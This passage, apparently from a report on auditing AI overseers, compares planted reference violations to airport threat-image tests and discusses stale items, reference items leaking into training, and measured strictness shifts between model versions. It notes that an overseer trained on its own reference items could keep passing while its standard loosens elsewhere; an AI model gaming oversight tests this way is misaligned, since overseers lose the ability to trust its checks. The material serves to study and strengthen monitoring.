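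Reference items become less useful over time. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its threat images every year, but average detection still rose toward the maximum. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. An overseer's reference set can also become outdated as agents get new tools and people revise their view of what is acceptable. Li recommends refreshing the set periodically. If the operator runs the old and new sets side by side for a while, they won't mistake the change of items for a change in the overseer.

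Reference items can also leak into training. Zhang and Yang's proposals came from conference submissions, and Qwen 3.6 correctly identified 29 percent of them, while Qwen 3.5 identified 12 percent. The gap between the two versions' scores was larger on the proposals that Qwen 3.6 recognized, though those proposals were also older and better rated. An overseer trained on its own reference items could keep passing the test while its standard loosened elsewhere. Planted violations appear in the same logs that a company might use for retraining, so someone has to remove them before the logs are used.

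Even a private, up-to-date reference set may give too large or too small an estimate of a shift. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on the 48 reference proposals but 0.73 stricter on the larger pool. Gemma's shift was larger on the reference set (0.30) than on the pool (0.11).

The set can include only violations that someone thought of. Airports therefore also use covert tests, which can cover bag searches and pat-downs that projected images don't test. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see only fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted image. Random audits of actions that an AI overseer did not flag can find new kinds of violation, which the operator can then add to the set.
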